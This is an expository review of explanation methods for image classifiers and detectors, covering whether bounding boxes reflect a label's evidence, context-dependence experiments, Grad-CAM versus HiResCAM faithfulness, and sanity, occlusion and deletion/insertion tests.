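Finally, a detector can replace the classifier, so that the label "husky" and its box come from the same network, rather than a separate detector supplying the reference region. The user still can't assume that the box shows the reason for the label. Training rewards the network only for a correct label and a well-placed box, and does not require the label to depend only on the pixels inside the box.

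### Why a correct box can rest on its surroundings

In the original R-CNN, it is nearly right to treat a box as the part of the image that determines its class score. The network computes the score from the cropped region and a narrow border around it, so a tree far outside the box cannot change the score. The tree can still affect the final list of detections, because selective search uses the whole image to propose regions and duplicate removal depends on the scores of other boxes.

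Fast R-CNN does not confine the classifier to the box in this way. Its window covers only cells inside the box, but each cell's receptive field extends well beyond the cell's own position. In VGG-16 the field is roughly 200 pixels across, so a cell at the edge of a box 100 pixels wide can depend on pixels 100 pixels outside it. For a square box, the area that can influence the score is up to 300 by 300 pixels, nine times the area of the box. The original R-CNN's border would add only 8 pixels on each side. Girshick mentions the large receptive fields of such windows, "often spanning the entire input image", as a reason training was slow, not as a problem for interpreting the boxes.

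These are upper limits, because pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence, as Luo and colleagues showed. The design allows surroundings to affect a label, but finding out how often they do requires an experiment.

Ren and colleagues write that their proposal network tells the rest of the detector "where to look". The network chooses the windows, but the feature values inside each window already depend on the surroundings. A proposal can also be larger than the area it was computed from. With VGG-16, the proposal network's receptive field is 228 pixels across, while its largest standard rectangles have the area of a square 512 pixels wide. Ren and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because one can roughly infer an object's extent from its middle.

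Mask R-CNN chooses an object's class in one branch of the network and draws its outline in another. When He and colleagues had the outline branch draw one outline regardless of class, instead of one for each class, its accuracy fell only from 30.3% to 29.7%. The network can evidently draw a good outline almost independently of the label. The outlines look even more like an explanation than boxes do because they follow the object closely, but a neat outline around a husky doesn't show that the network used the pixels inside it to choose the label "husky".

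### Experiments with misplaced objects and new backgrounds

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room, and ran a version of Faster R-CNN on the edited pictures. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled it a chair. Its detections of other objects also changed, even where the elephant did not overlap them. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it changed a chair's label to couch.

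To see how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detections before and after. They counted a position as affected if the original boxes and the new boxes of the same class had an average overlap below 0.5, which happened at 20.6% of positions. In most of these cases, the pasted object partly hid something, which would make detection harder for anyone. When the pasted object covered none of the original detections, the figure was 4.5%. Effects at a distance therefore did occur in this small sample, but they were uncommon.

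Part of the effect may come from something other than evidence in the surroundings. Pasting creates sharp edges that ordinary photographs lack. Removing duplicate boxes can also start a chain reaction, in which one box disappears, a box it had suppressed returns, and that box suppresses another. Unfamiliar combinations, such as elephants and sofas, may also contribute, but Rosenfeld and colleagues saw similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same picture. The detector labeled a cow's foot a "remote" when it was near a television.

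Their most direct test used YOLOv3, a one-stage detector that had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box left the label unchanged. Blanking the background inside the box as well changed it to "cat". When they put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog", although the pixels inside had stayed the same. This shows that pixels outside a box can change its label, but a single picture gives only modest support to their broader view that such interference is perhaps the root cause of most of the errors they saw.

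*ContextShift* tests the same dependence on a much larger scale and with current detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues took COCO photographs with a single labelled object, kept the object and replaced everything else with a photograph of another scene. They chose scenes without detectable objects, so that any correct detection had to be of the original one. The number of missed objects rose for every detector:

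| Detector | Rise in missed objects | Change in false detections |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 90% | −61% |
| D-FINE | 152% | −33% |
| YOLO26 | 159% | −48% |
| RF-DETR | 184% | −53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 227% | −42% |

The percentages are relative to each detector's own errors on the original photographs, so a detector that missed very few objects there can show a large rise. This makes them a poor basis for ranking the five detectors. On a strange background, all five tended to miss the object rather than mislabel it. Average precision only partly reflected this. Faster R-CNN kept about 89% of its average precision while the number of objects it missed more than tripled.

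Pasting could again explain some of the losses, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also compared objects in unmodified COCO photographs, sorted by how often such an object occurs in that type of scene. They report the same behaviour there. Detection peaked at intermediate frequencies and got worse towards both extremes, so a more typical scene does not always make an object easier to detect.

These missing boxes are a serious problem for anyone who uses a detector to supply reference regions. Photographs with unusual backgrounds, such as a husky on a beach, reveal when a husky classifier relies on snow, but the detector is also more likely to miss the dog in them. If the user drops every picture without a box, the check will run mostly on familiar scenes and may make the classifier look better than it is. Drawing boxes by hand for the unusual pictures would avoid this.

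Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that context can help with objects that are small or partly hidden, so relying on surroundings is not always a fault. A few grey pixels on a desk may only be recognisable as a computer mouse because of the keyboard next to them. Whether such a cue is a shortcut depends on the task and on whether the objects will still appear together when the classifier is used. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) proposes tracing such pairings by masking one kind of object and measuring how well a detector still finds another. If two different detectors depend on the same pairs, the training pictures are the likely source.

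### Heat maps for detectors

If a box doesn't show what a detector used, a heat map might, but making one is harder for a detector than for a classifier. Given a photograph of three dogs, a classifier produces one score for "dog", while a detector produces at least three. Each detection also has four box coordinates, which may depend on different pixels. A user has to choose which of these numbers to explain.

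*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) describes several methods that make a map for one detection at a time. D-RISE covers random parts of the picture and records how the detection changes. It needs no access to the network's interior, but it takes many runs. ODAM adapts Grad-CAM by taking gradients for a single detected object. EIVE's own method, for DETR-type detectors, takes the weights with which an object query gathers information from each position in the picture and combines them over several layers into a map. It needs neither gradients nor repeated runs.

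Xiang and colleagues argue that such a map is closer to the detector's computation than one made afterwards. This is true of the step where the query gathers information, since the weights control what it gathers. But by then the transformer has already mixed information from the whole picture into every position, so a map that falls on the dog may still include information about the snow that was mixed into the dog's position earlier. A Grad-CAM cell with a large receptive field has the same weakness.

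*PIEDet* (2026) raises two objections to explanation maps made after the prediction. They are separate from the detector's decision process, so their faithfulness to it is hard to guarantee. They also show where the important pixels are, but not what concept those pixels represent.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, 2023) tested whether heat maps for detectors change when random numbers replace the trained weights, as maps that reflect what the network has learned should. They tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. They judged by eye how much the maps changed on 15 COCO pictures. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, which are both one-stage detectors. On Faster R-CNN,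 integrated gradients scored 5, but guided backpropagation scored only 1 because its maps kept a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random.

Padmanabhan and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions from these results. In the discussion they write that every method passes the test, but in the captions they write that Faster R-CNN fails. They also conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both this test and a second one, which compares a detector with a copy trained on random labels, but they used only SSD in the second experiment. The scores are more useful than these conclusions. They suggest that the same explanation method can work acceptably on one detector and badly on another, so a user would have to repeat the test for each combination of method and detector. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or ODAM, so their low score for guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN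 does not apply to either.

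## Does Grad-CAM highlight only what the network used?

Grad-CAM can highlight places that had no effect on the class score, because its averaging step gives each feature map a single weight. For some networks, a small change to the formula removes this error. Even then, Grad-CAM highlights the position of a feature-map cell, and the pixels that gave the cell its value may be somewhere else.

### One weight for two corners

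Suppose a network ends in one feature map of two by two cells, and a final linear layer multiplies each cell by its own weight:

```
feature map      weights

4  0             3  0
0  4             0  0
```

The class score is 3 × 4 = 12, and all of it comes from the top left cell. The bottom right cell is just as active, but the final layer multiplies it by zero. If the feature map responds to pointed ears, there could be a husky in each of these corners, and only the one in the top left would affect the score.

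The gradient of the score at each cell is that cell's weight, so the four gradients are 3, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.75 and multiplies the whole feature map by the result. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead:

```
Grad-CAM         HiResCAM

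3  0             12  0
0  3              0  0
```

Grad-CAM marks both corners equally, and HiResCAM marks only the one that counted.

Averaging can also erase evidence. Suppose only the top left cell is active, again with the value 4, and the weights are 3 there and −2 in the other three cells. The score is still 12, but the average gradient is −0.75, so Grad-CAM computes −3 for the top left cell, which ReLU sets to zero. The map is blank, even though that cell was strong evidence for the class. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) describes how a negative average makes the whole feature map negative, with the most active cells becoming the most negative.

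How much does the averaging cost in general? Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, answer this with a short proof. Let G be a table of all the gradients, with a row for each position and a column for each feature map, and let W be the table of weights that a method uses in its place. If the feature maps change slightly, by ΔA, the method's prediction of the change in the score is off by at most

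‖G − W‖ · ‖ΔA‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. HiResCAM uses G itself, so this error is zero. Grad-CAM's W has the same number at every position within a column. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compare it with the best W that applies one spatial pattern to all feature maps, scaled differently for each. Grad-CAM's W is never closer to G than this, and it is strictly worse unless a flat pattern happens to be the best one. An object that fills only part of the picture will usually produce gradients that are not flat.

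### What HiResCAM guarantees

HiResCAM's formula is

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j).

Draelos and Carin prove that this map is exact for networks that end in one linear layer. Such a layer has a weight wₖ(i, j) for every cell of every feature map, plus a constant b, so the class score is

S = b + Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j).

The gradient at a cell is just wₖ(i, j). Putting this into HiResCAM's formula gives

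H(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j),

which is the amount that position (i, j) adds to the score. The cells of the map add up to S − b. In the example with two active corners, HiResCAM's cells add up to the full 12, while Grad-CAM's add up to 6.

The proof holds only if the gradient is a fixed weight. VGG-16 ends in several linear layers with ReLUs between them, so its gradients describe only the effect of small changes to the current image. Draelos and Carin write that neither method has a guarantee for such networks, and that they know of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every convolutional network. For sensitive uses, they recommend CAM on a pooled network, or HiResCAM on a network that ends in a single linear layer.

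One experiment measured how far Grad-CAM departs from the exact map in practice, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 trained to end in one linear layer without pooling. It calculated the distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells on the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation photographs. For ResNet-34, Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0 for every class and both networks, because its formula and the reference are the same calculation. Grad-CAM's distances show that averaging changes the maps of trained networks, but we can't tell from a distance of 3.03 whether anyone looking at the map would notice.

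Draelos and Carin picked 250 pairs of a photograph and a class at random and showed online workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for each pair side by side, without saying which was which. Five workers answered each of three questions about every pair, which gave 3,750 answers from 42 people. Workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of the answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the objects' true outlines slightly better, with a mean IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM on ResNet-34.

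So the less faithful map looked better to people and scored better on IoU. Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging puts too much emphasis on feature maps that happen to cover more of the object. This helps users who want to find the object, but it can mislead those checking the classifier by moving the heat towards where they hope to see it. In one of their photographs, the Grad-CAM map suggests that the network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but the HiResCAM map also marks other parts of the picture.

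Grad-CAM doesn't always score best on localisation. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divided the share of heat inside the target by the target's share of the picture, so that an evenly coloured map would score 1. On brain scans, Grad-CAM scored 1.65 and HiResCAM 2.02. Their own method, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the gradients, scored 2.19, although it reproduces the gradients less exactly than HiResCAM does. A map scores higher on this measure when more of its heat is inside the target, while IoU also depends on how much of the target the heat covers, which may be why the two studies rank the methods differently.

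Draelos and Carin argue that IoU should never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct, but that the IoU of an exact map can reveal something about the network. They take HiResCAM's low IoU as a sign that their networks partly relied on the background. That is plausible, but a network that recognised dogs by their faces alone would also have a low IoU.

### Heat on the wrong organ

A map that wrongly highlights the background can make a sound classifier look faulty. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) compared the methods on AxialNet, a network they built to detect 80 abnormalities in chest scans. AxialNet scores each slice with a linear layer and averages the scores. Averaging is a weighted sum, so HiResCAM's guarantee still holds.

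In published examples for three lung findings (groundglass, opacity and aspiration), Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart or the body wall. HiResCAM, applied to the same network and the same scans, highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

Draelos and Carin guess at the cause. These abnormalities look light grey, so they may activate feature maps that respond to light grey. The heart is lighter than the lung tissue next to it and would activate the same feature maps even more. Even if the final layer gives the cells over the heart hardly any weight, Grad-CAM applies the same average weight to the heart and lungs.

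For three other findings, including honeycombing of the lung, both maps looked reasonable. Draelos and Carin do not count how often Grad-CAM picks the wrong organ, but they report how much of the marked area lay in organs where the finding can occur. The average was 21.4% for Grad-CAM and 27.6% for HiResCAM. This comparison favours HiResCAM, because they had trained the network with a penalty computed from HiResCAM's maps. For a version trained without the penalty, the averages were almost equal, at 20.1% for Grad-CAM and 20.7% for HiResCAM, despite the striking examples of Grad-CAM marking the wrong organ.

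### Where the two methods agree

On many popular networks, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer. ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet normally average each feature map before the final linear layer. This makes the gradient equal at every cell of a feature map, so both methods produce the same map as CAM.

*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) reports matching results on ImageNet photographs. At the lowest of three thresholds, both methods had an IoU of 38.76% with the labelled boxes, and they also matched each other at the other two thresholds.

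The agreement holds only if the chosen layer feeds directly into the pooling. Picking an earlier layer of a ResNet to get a finer grid brings back the averaging error, and networks without pooling have it even at the last layer. Zhang and Günther tested face-recognition networks, which keep a separate weight for every cell. Deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest hurt recognition less than deleting those ranked highest by a cell-by-cell variant, so Grad-CAM had ranked the pixels less well.

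### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

In most experiments, nobody knows which parts of a picture the network used. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this problem in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by building a network that cannot use the bottom of the picture, so any highlighting there must be wrong.

They started from VGG-16 and removed its last pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed every weight attached to the bottom nine rows of this grid at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the label.

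The network can use more of the picture than this suggests. The top five rows of cells lie over the first 80 rows of pixels, but the receptive fields of the fifth row reach 90 pixels further down, so the network can use the first 170 of the picture's 224 rows. The remaining 54 rows, 24% of the picture, cannot affect the output.

The masked network's top label was still correct for 66.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for an otherwise identical network without the mask.

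Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler, untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the picture are zero. All the other weights are random. If the network has more than 20 feature maps, Grad-CAM's expected heat is above zero at every cell whose patch of the picture is not completely black, even in the half the network ignores.

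With random weights, the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average across random networks is above zero. In any single random network, an ignored cell has about an even chance of staying blank. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that the theorem covers only untrained networks, and the experiment was meant to test whether the effect survives training.

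For this they made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture has one animal in the part the network can see and another of the same kind mostly in the part it cannot. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 from another. The seam between the two is obvious, so they made a more natural set, STACK-GEN, by prompting an image generator for photographs of one animal stacked on top of another and cropping the results.

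They then divided the size of the heat in the unseen strip by the size of the heat in the whole map, measuring size as the square root of the summed squares:

| Method | Where a feature map's weight comes from | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | adjusted average of positive gradients | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, with active cells counting more | 23.8% | 22.8% |
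| Score-CAM | score when the feature map masks the picture | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in the score when the feature map is removed | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | a search for the weights that raise the score most | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern across the feature maps, ignoring the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | a separate gradient for each cell | 0% | 0% |

Because of the squaring, these percentages are not plain shares of the heat, and a uniform map would score 49%, not 24%. Grad-CAM's 22% is well below the score for a uniform map, but it should be zero. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map. The results varied a good deal between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

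Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients, yet they failed about as badly as Grad-CAM. This suggests that the main cause is using a single weight for each feature map. A convolutional layer applies the same kernels everywhere, so the animal at the bottom activates many of the same feature maps as the animal at the top. If a feature map gets a high weight because of the upper animal, the heatmap also highlights the lower one.

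HiResCAM's map had to be zero in the masked rows because the gradient is zero at every cell there. This result does not extend the earlier proof to this network, which still has several fully connected layers.

HiResCAM also made the opposite mistake, since it can never highlight 82 rows of pixels that can affect the label. Its maps were always blank over the bottom 136 rows, or 61% of the picture, but only the bottom 54 rows (24%) could not affect the label.

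### From cells to pixels

HiResCAM leaves those rows blank because it places each contribution at the position of a cell. A tiny example shows how an exact account of the cells can still mark the wrong pixel. Take a row of five pixels and a kernel with the weights 0, 0, 1, which copies the pixel to the right of its centre:

```
pixels         0  0  0  1  0
feature map       0  1  0
```

The bright pixel is the fourth, but the active cell sits over the third, which is black. If the class score is the sum of the cells, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both identify the right cell but put all their heat on the black pixel under it, not on the bright pixel that activated it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as the worst case for CAM, in which the map may give no heat at all to the pixel responsible for the prediction.

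A shift of one pixel would not matter, but the error can be far larger in late layers. According to *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the theoretical receptive field in ResNet-101 is 1,027 pixels across, more than four times the width of a typical input. The usual error is much smaller than this, because pixels' influence follows the bell curve that Luo and colleagues found and is strongest near the centre of the field. In the masked VGG, for example, pixels just below HiResCAM's last coloured row probably affect the fifth row of cells a good deal, and pixels 80 rows further down probably have almost no effect on it.

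Zhang and Günther changed a picture in up to 500 small steps to push the values of one cell in a trained network towards zero, then marked the pixels that had changed most. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended mainly on the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In a fairly shallow face-recognition network, each cell depended on roughly the pixels beneath it, but in deeper ones, cells along the top edge depended on the middle of the face.

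These patterns are a bigger problem for heat maps than a wide bell curve would be, because a curve centred on the cell would still put the heat in about the right place. But Zhang and Günther show them for only a few pictures, and the pixels that most easily silence a cell may not be the ones that normally activate it. Their conclusion that CAM-type methods are unreliable on deep networks seems too general for this evidence. The evidence does justify caution about small differences in position, such as whether the heat falls on a husky's ear or on the snow just behind it.

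Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested for the same weakness in explanations that don't use gradient averaging. They studied networks that classify a bird by comparing each cell with stored examples of bird parts. The explanation for a label comes from enlarging the grid of similarities and drawing a box around the strongest area. Sacha and colleagues changed only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would most weaken the match inside it. If the box contained everything that mattered, these changes would have had no effect. In one example the match lost 75% of its strength, and in another the box moved. Because the changes were chosen to do the most damage, the results show that pixels outside the box can affect the match, but not how much they affect it in ordinary photographs.

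*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes enlarging the grid by spreading each cell's heat over a bell curve as wide as the cell's effective receptive field, whereas Grad-CAM only blends it with neighbouring cells. The resulting map shows more accurately where the evidence might have come from. It still doesn't show which pixels under the curve mattered, because the curve has the same shape for every cell and every picture.

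Cell size also limits how precisely the map can locate a target. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that the hottest point of an enlarged map always lies at the centre of a cell. A target small enough to fit between cell centres can therefore count as a miss in the pointing game, no matter how good the weights are. They reason that a target should cover at least two by two cells to avoid this. On a 7 by 7 grid, four cells are about 8% of the picture, so a distant husky could easily be too small. In their tests, adding a finer layer to the map began to help for targets smaller than 3.3 to 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four.

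### Cancelled evidence and flat gradients

Even exact cell contributions lose information when they are turned into a picture. Taimeskhanov and colleagues define HiResCAM with the same final ReLU as Grad-CAM, so its map also hides every cell that lowered the score, such as those covering the snow in the earlier "husky" example.

Evidence can also cancel within a cell. If ears add 5 and snow subtracts 4 at the same position, the cell gets a faint 1, and the user cannot tell that two strong signals were combined. Keeping the negative cells would not reveal this, so the user would have to look at each feature map's contribution separately.

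Gradients can also vanish where the evidence is strong. As Eshghi and colleagues put it, they measure local sensitivity, which need not be the same as causal contribution. For example, suppose the amount of ear-like evidence is x and the later layers compute

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The score rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, slightly more or less evidence doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are blank, even though removing the ears completely would lower the score from 1 to 0.

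*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) addresses this by combining Grad-CAM with integrated gradients. In the example, the gradient is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the evidence, 2, gives the full score of 1. However, the program has to compute gradients at many points, and the result depends on where the path starts.

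Wang and colleagues suspect that vanishing gradients partly explain why Grad-CAM's weights can rank feature maps in the wrong order. They used three feature maps, with weights 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, one at a time as masks over the picture. The map with the highest weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the score least. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a weight describes the effect of a small rise in a feature map, while the total effect also depends on how active the map is. The masked pictures were also unlike anything in the training data.

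Rescaling makes vanished gradients harder to spot. It restores the original pattern if all the gradients shrink by the same factor, but if they shrink unevenly, it gives the strongest colour to whatever is left, however little that affects the score. It is therefore useful to check the largest value in the map before rescaling, because if that value is close to zero, the bright colours may mean very little.

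## How can a heat map be tested against its network?

HiResCAM's guarantee covers only networks that end in a single linear layer. For other networks, researchers have to test whether a map is faithful by changing the network, the picture or the chosen class and checking whether the map and the class score respond as they should.

### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the scrambling test that Padmanabhan and colleagues later used on detectors. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random numbers to see whether its heat maps changed. They started with the layer that produces the class scores and worked down to the first layer, comparing the new map with the original after each step. They also scrambled single layers and left the others intact.

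In the two-by-two husky example, the weights were 2 for ears and −1 for snow, so the map marked the ears. If scrambling changes these weights to −0.5 and 1.5, the map marks the snow. The feature maps stay the same because they come from earlier layers.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only memorise these labels, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a heat map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't explain how pictures relate to their labels.

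"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that Grad-CAM passed two tests. Its maps changed when the researchers scrambled the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and became more fragmented when they trained a network on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. The whiskers and stripes in a Guided Grad-CAM picture may therefore come from the photograph, regardless of what the network has learned.

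Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how one measures change. Its maps stayed close to the originals on one measure, structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. So did the maps from the two methods that failed.

SSIM has a weakness that may partly explain this. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that it contains the factor

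(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is about 0.01, which counts as an excellent result. Two smooth blobs that partly overlap might have a covariance of 0.02, which gives about 0.51. A method that drew random specks would pass easily, while Grad-CAM's smooth maps are at a disadvantage.

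Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after scrambling. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of still water, no later layer can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random. When they scrambled VGG-16 from its twelfth layer up, maps made with another explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, still showed a lake surface and some grass as unimportant and still marked the outline of a fish. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers carry information past the scrambled part. Scrambling one late layer left the scores of the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

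Some methods keep the outlines of the picture because they multiply by its pixel values, as integrated gradients does with its averaged gradients. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left out this multiplication in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, and the SSIM between maps from the original and scrambled networks fell to almost half. On a text classifier, the maps changed clearly after scrambling with or without the multiplication, so a result on pictures may not hold for other kinds of data. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by feature maps, which could preserve some of the pattern if only the last layers are scrambled.

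Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the scrambling test on several methods related to Grad-CAM, using 60 brain scans and averaging over five random scramblings. They measured similarity with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all places in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They ignored its sign, so the average can be above 0 even for unrelated maps.

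| Method | Classifier layer scrambled | Down to a middle block | Down to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |

Eigen-CAM's 1.000 follows from its formula, which uses only the feature maps, and scrambling the classifier layer doesn't change those. LayerCAM uses gradients but drops the negative ones. With random weights, about half the gradients at each cell are positive, so adding up hundreds of feature maps this way probably shows where the network is active regardless of class. Grad-CAM++ also drops negative gradients, which may explain its 0.683.

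Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compare both Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM to edge detectors. The comparison goes too far for Eigen-CAM, because its maps changed a good deal once the scrambling reached the feature maps. Those maps depend on what the network has learned to detect, but not on how the classifier uses it, which is still a serious fault in a check on a classifier. A method with this fault can still score well on localisation. LayerCAM's hottest point fell inside the tumour in 30.7% of scans, the best result of any existing method they tested, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM.

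### Covering one patch at a time

A more direct test is to change the picture and leave the network as it is. The tester covers one patch, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. Repeating this across the picture gives a map of measured effects to compare with the heat map.

Suppose covering four patches in turn lowers the "husky" score by 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the heat on those patches is 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The heat map has the first two in the wrong order. With n patches and a difference d between each patch's two ranks, the Spearman correlation is

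1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Selvaraju and colleagues ran this test on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC. Grad-CAM's average correlation was 0.254, compared with 0.220 for c-MWP (which traces a class score back through the network as a set of probabilities), 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. It may be the most faithful of these four, but a correlation of 0.254 means that the order of patches by heat often differs greatly from their order by measured effect.

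Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the scrambling test, had the highest score, 0.261. It may have scored well because covering an object's outlines tends to lower the network's score for that object, so a method that traces outlines will partly agree with the measured drops even if it reveals little about the network. Binder and colleagues found a similar conflict. When they scrambled the network, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients, but it did clearly better when they covered parts of the picture.

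Covering single patches can also miss evidence. Take the earlier example of a score that stops rising,

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

and suppose each of a husky's two ears adds 1 to x. With both ears visible, x is 2 and the score is 1. Covering either ear leaves x at 1 and the score unchanged, so each ear looks unimportant. Covering both lowers the score to 0. A heat map that marked the ears would then be correct but would disagree with the test.

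### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests that change a picture cumulatively. In *deletion*, a program removes pixels in the order given by the heat map, hottest first, and records the probability of the class as it goes. In *insertion*, it starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels changed. A good map should have a small deletion area, because removing the important pixels first makes the probability fall quickly, and a large insertion area, because restoring them first makes it rise quickly.

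For example, suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a husky on a sofa a probability of 0.9 for "husky". One heat map ranks the dog first and another ranks the sofa first. Changing a quarter of the pixels at a time might give these probabilities:

| Test and map | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, dog first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Deletion, sofa first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.56 |
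| Insertion, dog first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, sofa first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, each a quarter wide and as high as the average of its two ends. In the first row, the strip heights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.05 and 0 add up to 0.85, and a quarter of that is 0.21.

The test does not use a box around the dog. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided boxes because a network may recognise a car partly by the road, and a map that correctly marked the road would score lower if it were compared with a box around the car.

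An area of 0.21 means little by itself, since some pictures lose their label after almost any change. A useful control is to remove pixels in random order. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, did this with 200 photographs of hand signs:

| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
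|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Both methods beat the random order, and Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ on both measures, although Grad-CAM++ produced sharper maps. The heat from Grad-CAM++ stayed close to the fingers, while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Ahmed and Syfullah think the network combines evidence from the whole hand, so the broader map describes it better.

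They also dimmed each picture wherever its map had little heat. The network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average with Grad-CAM++ maps and by 53.7% with Grad-CAM maps. This comparison is less fair, because a compact map leaves less of the picture visible even if it ranks the pixels perfectly. Deletion and insertion avoid this problem because they use only the order of the pixels.

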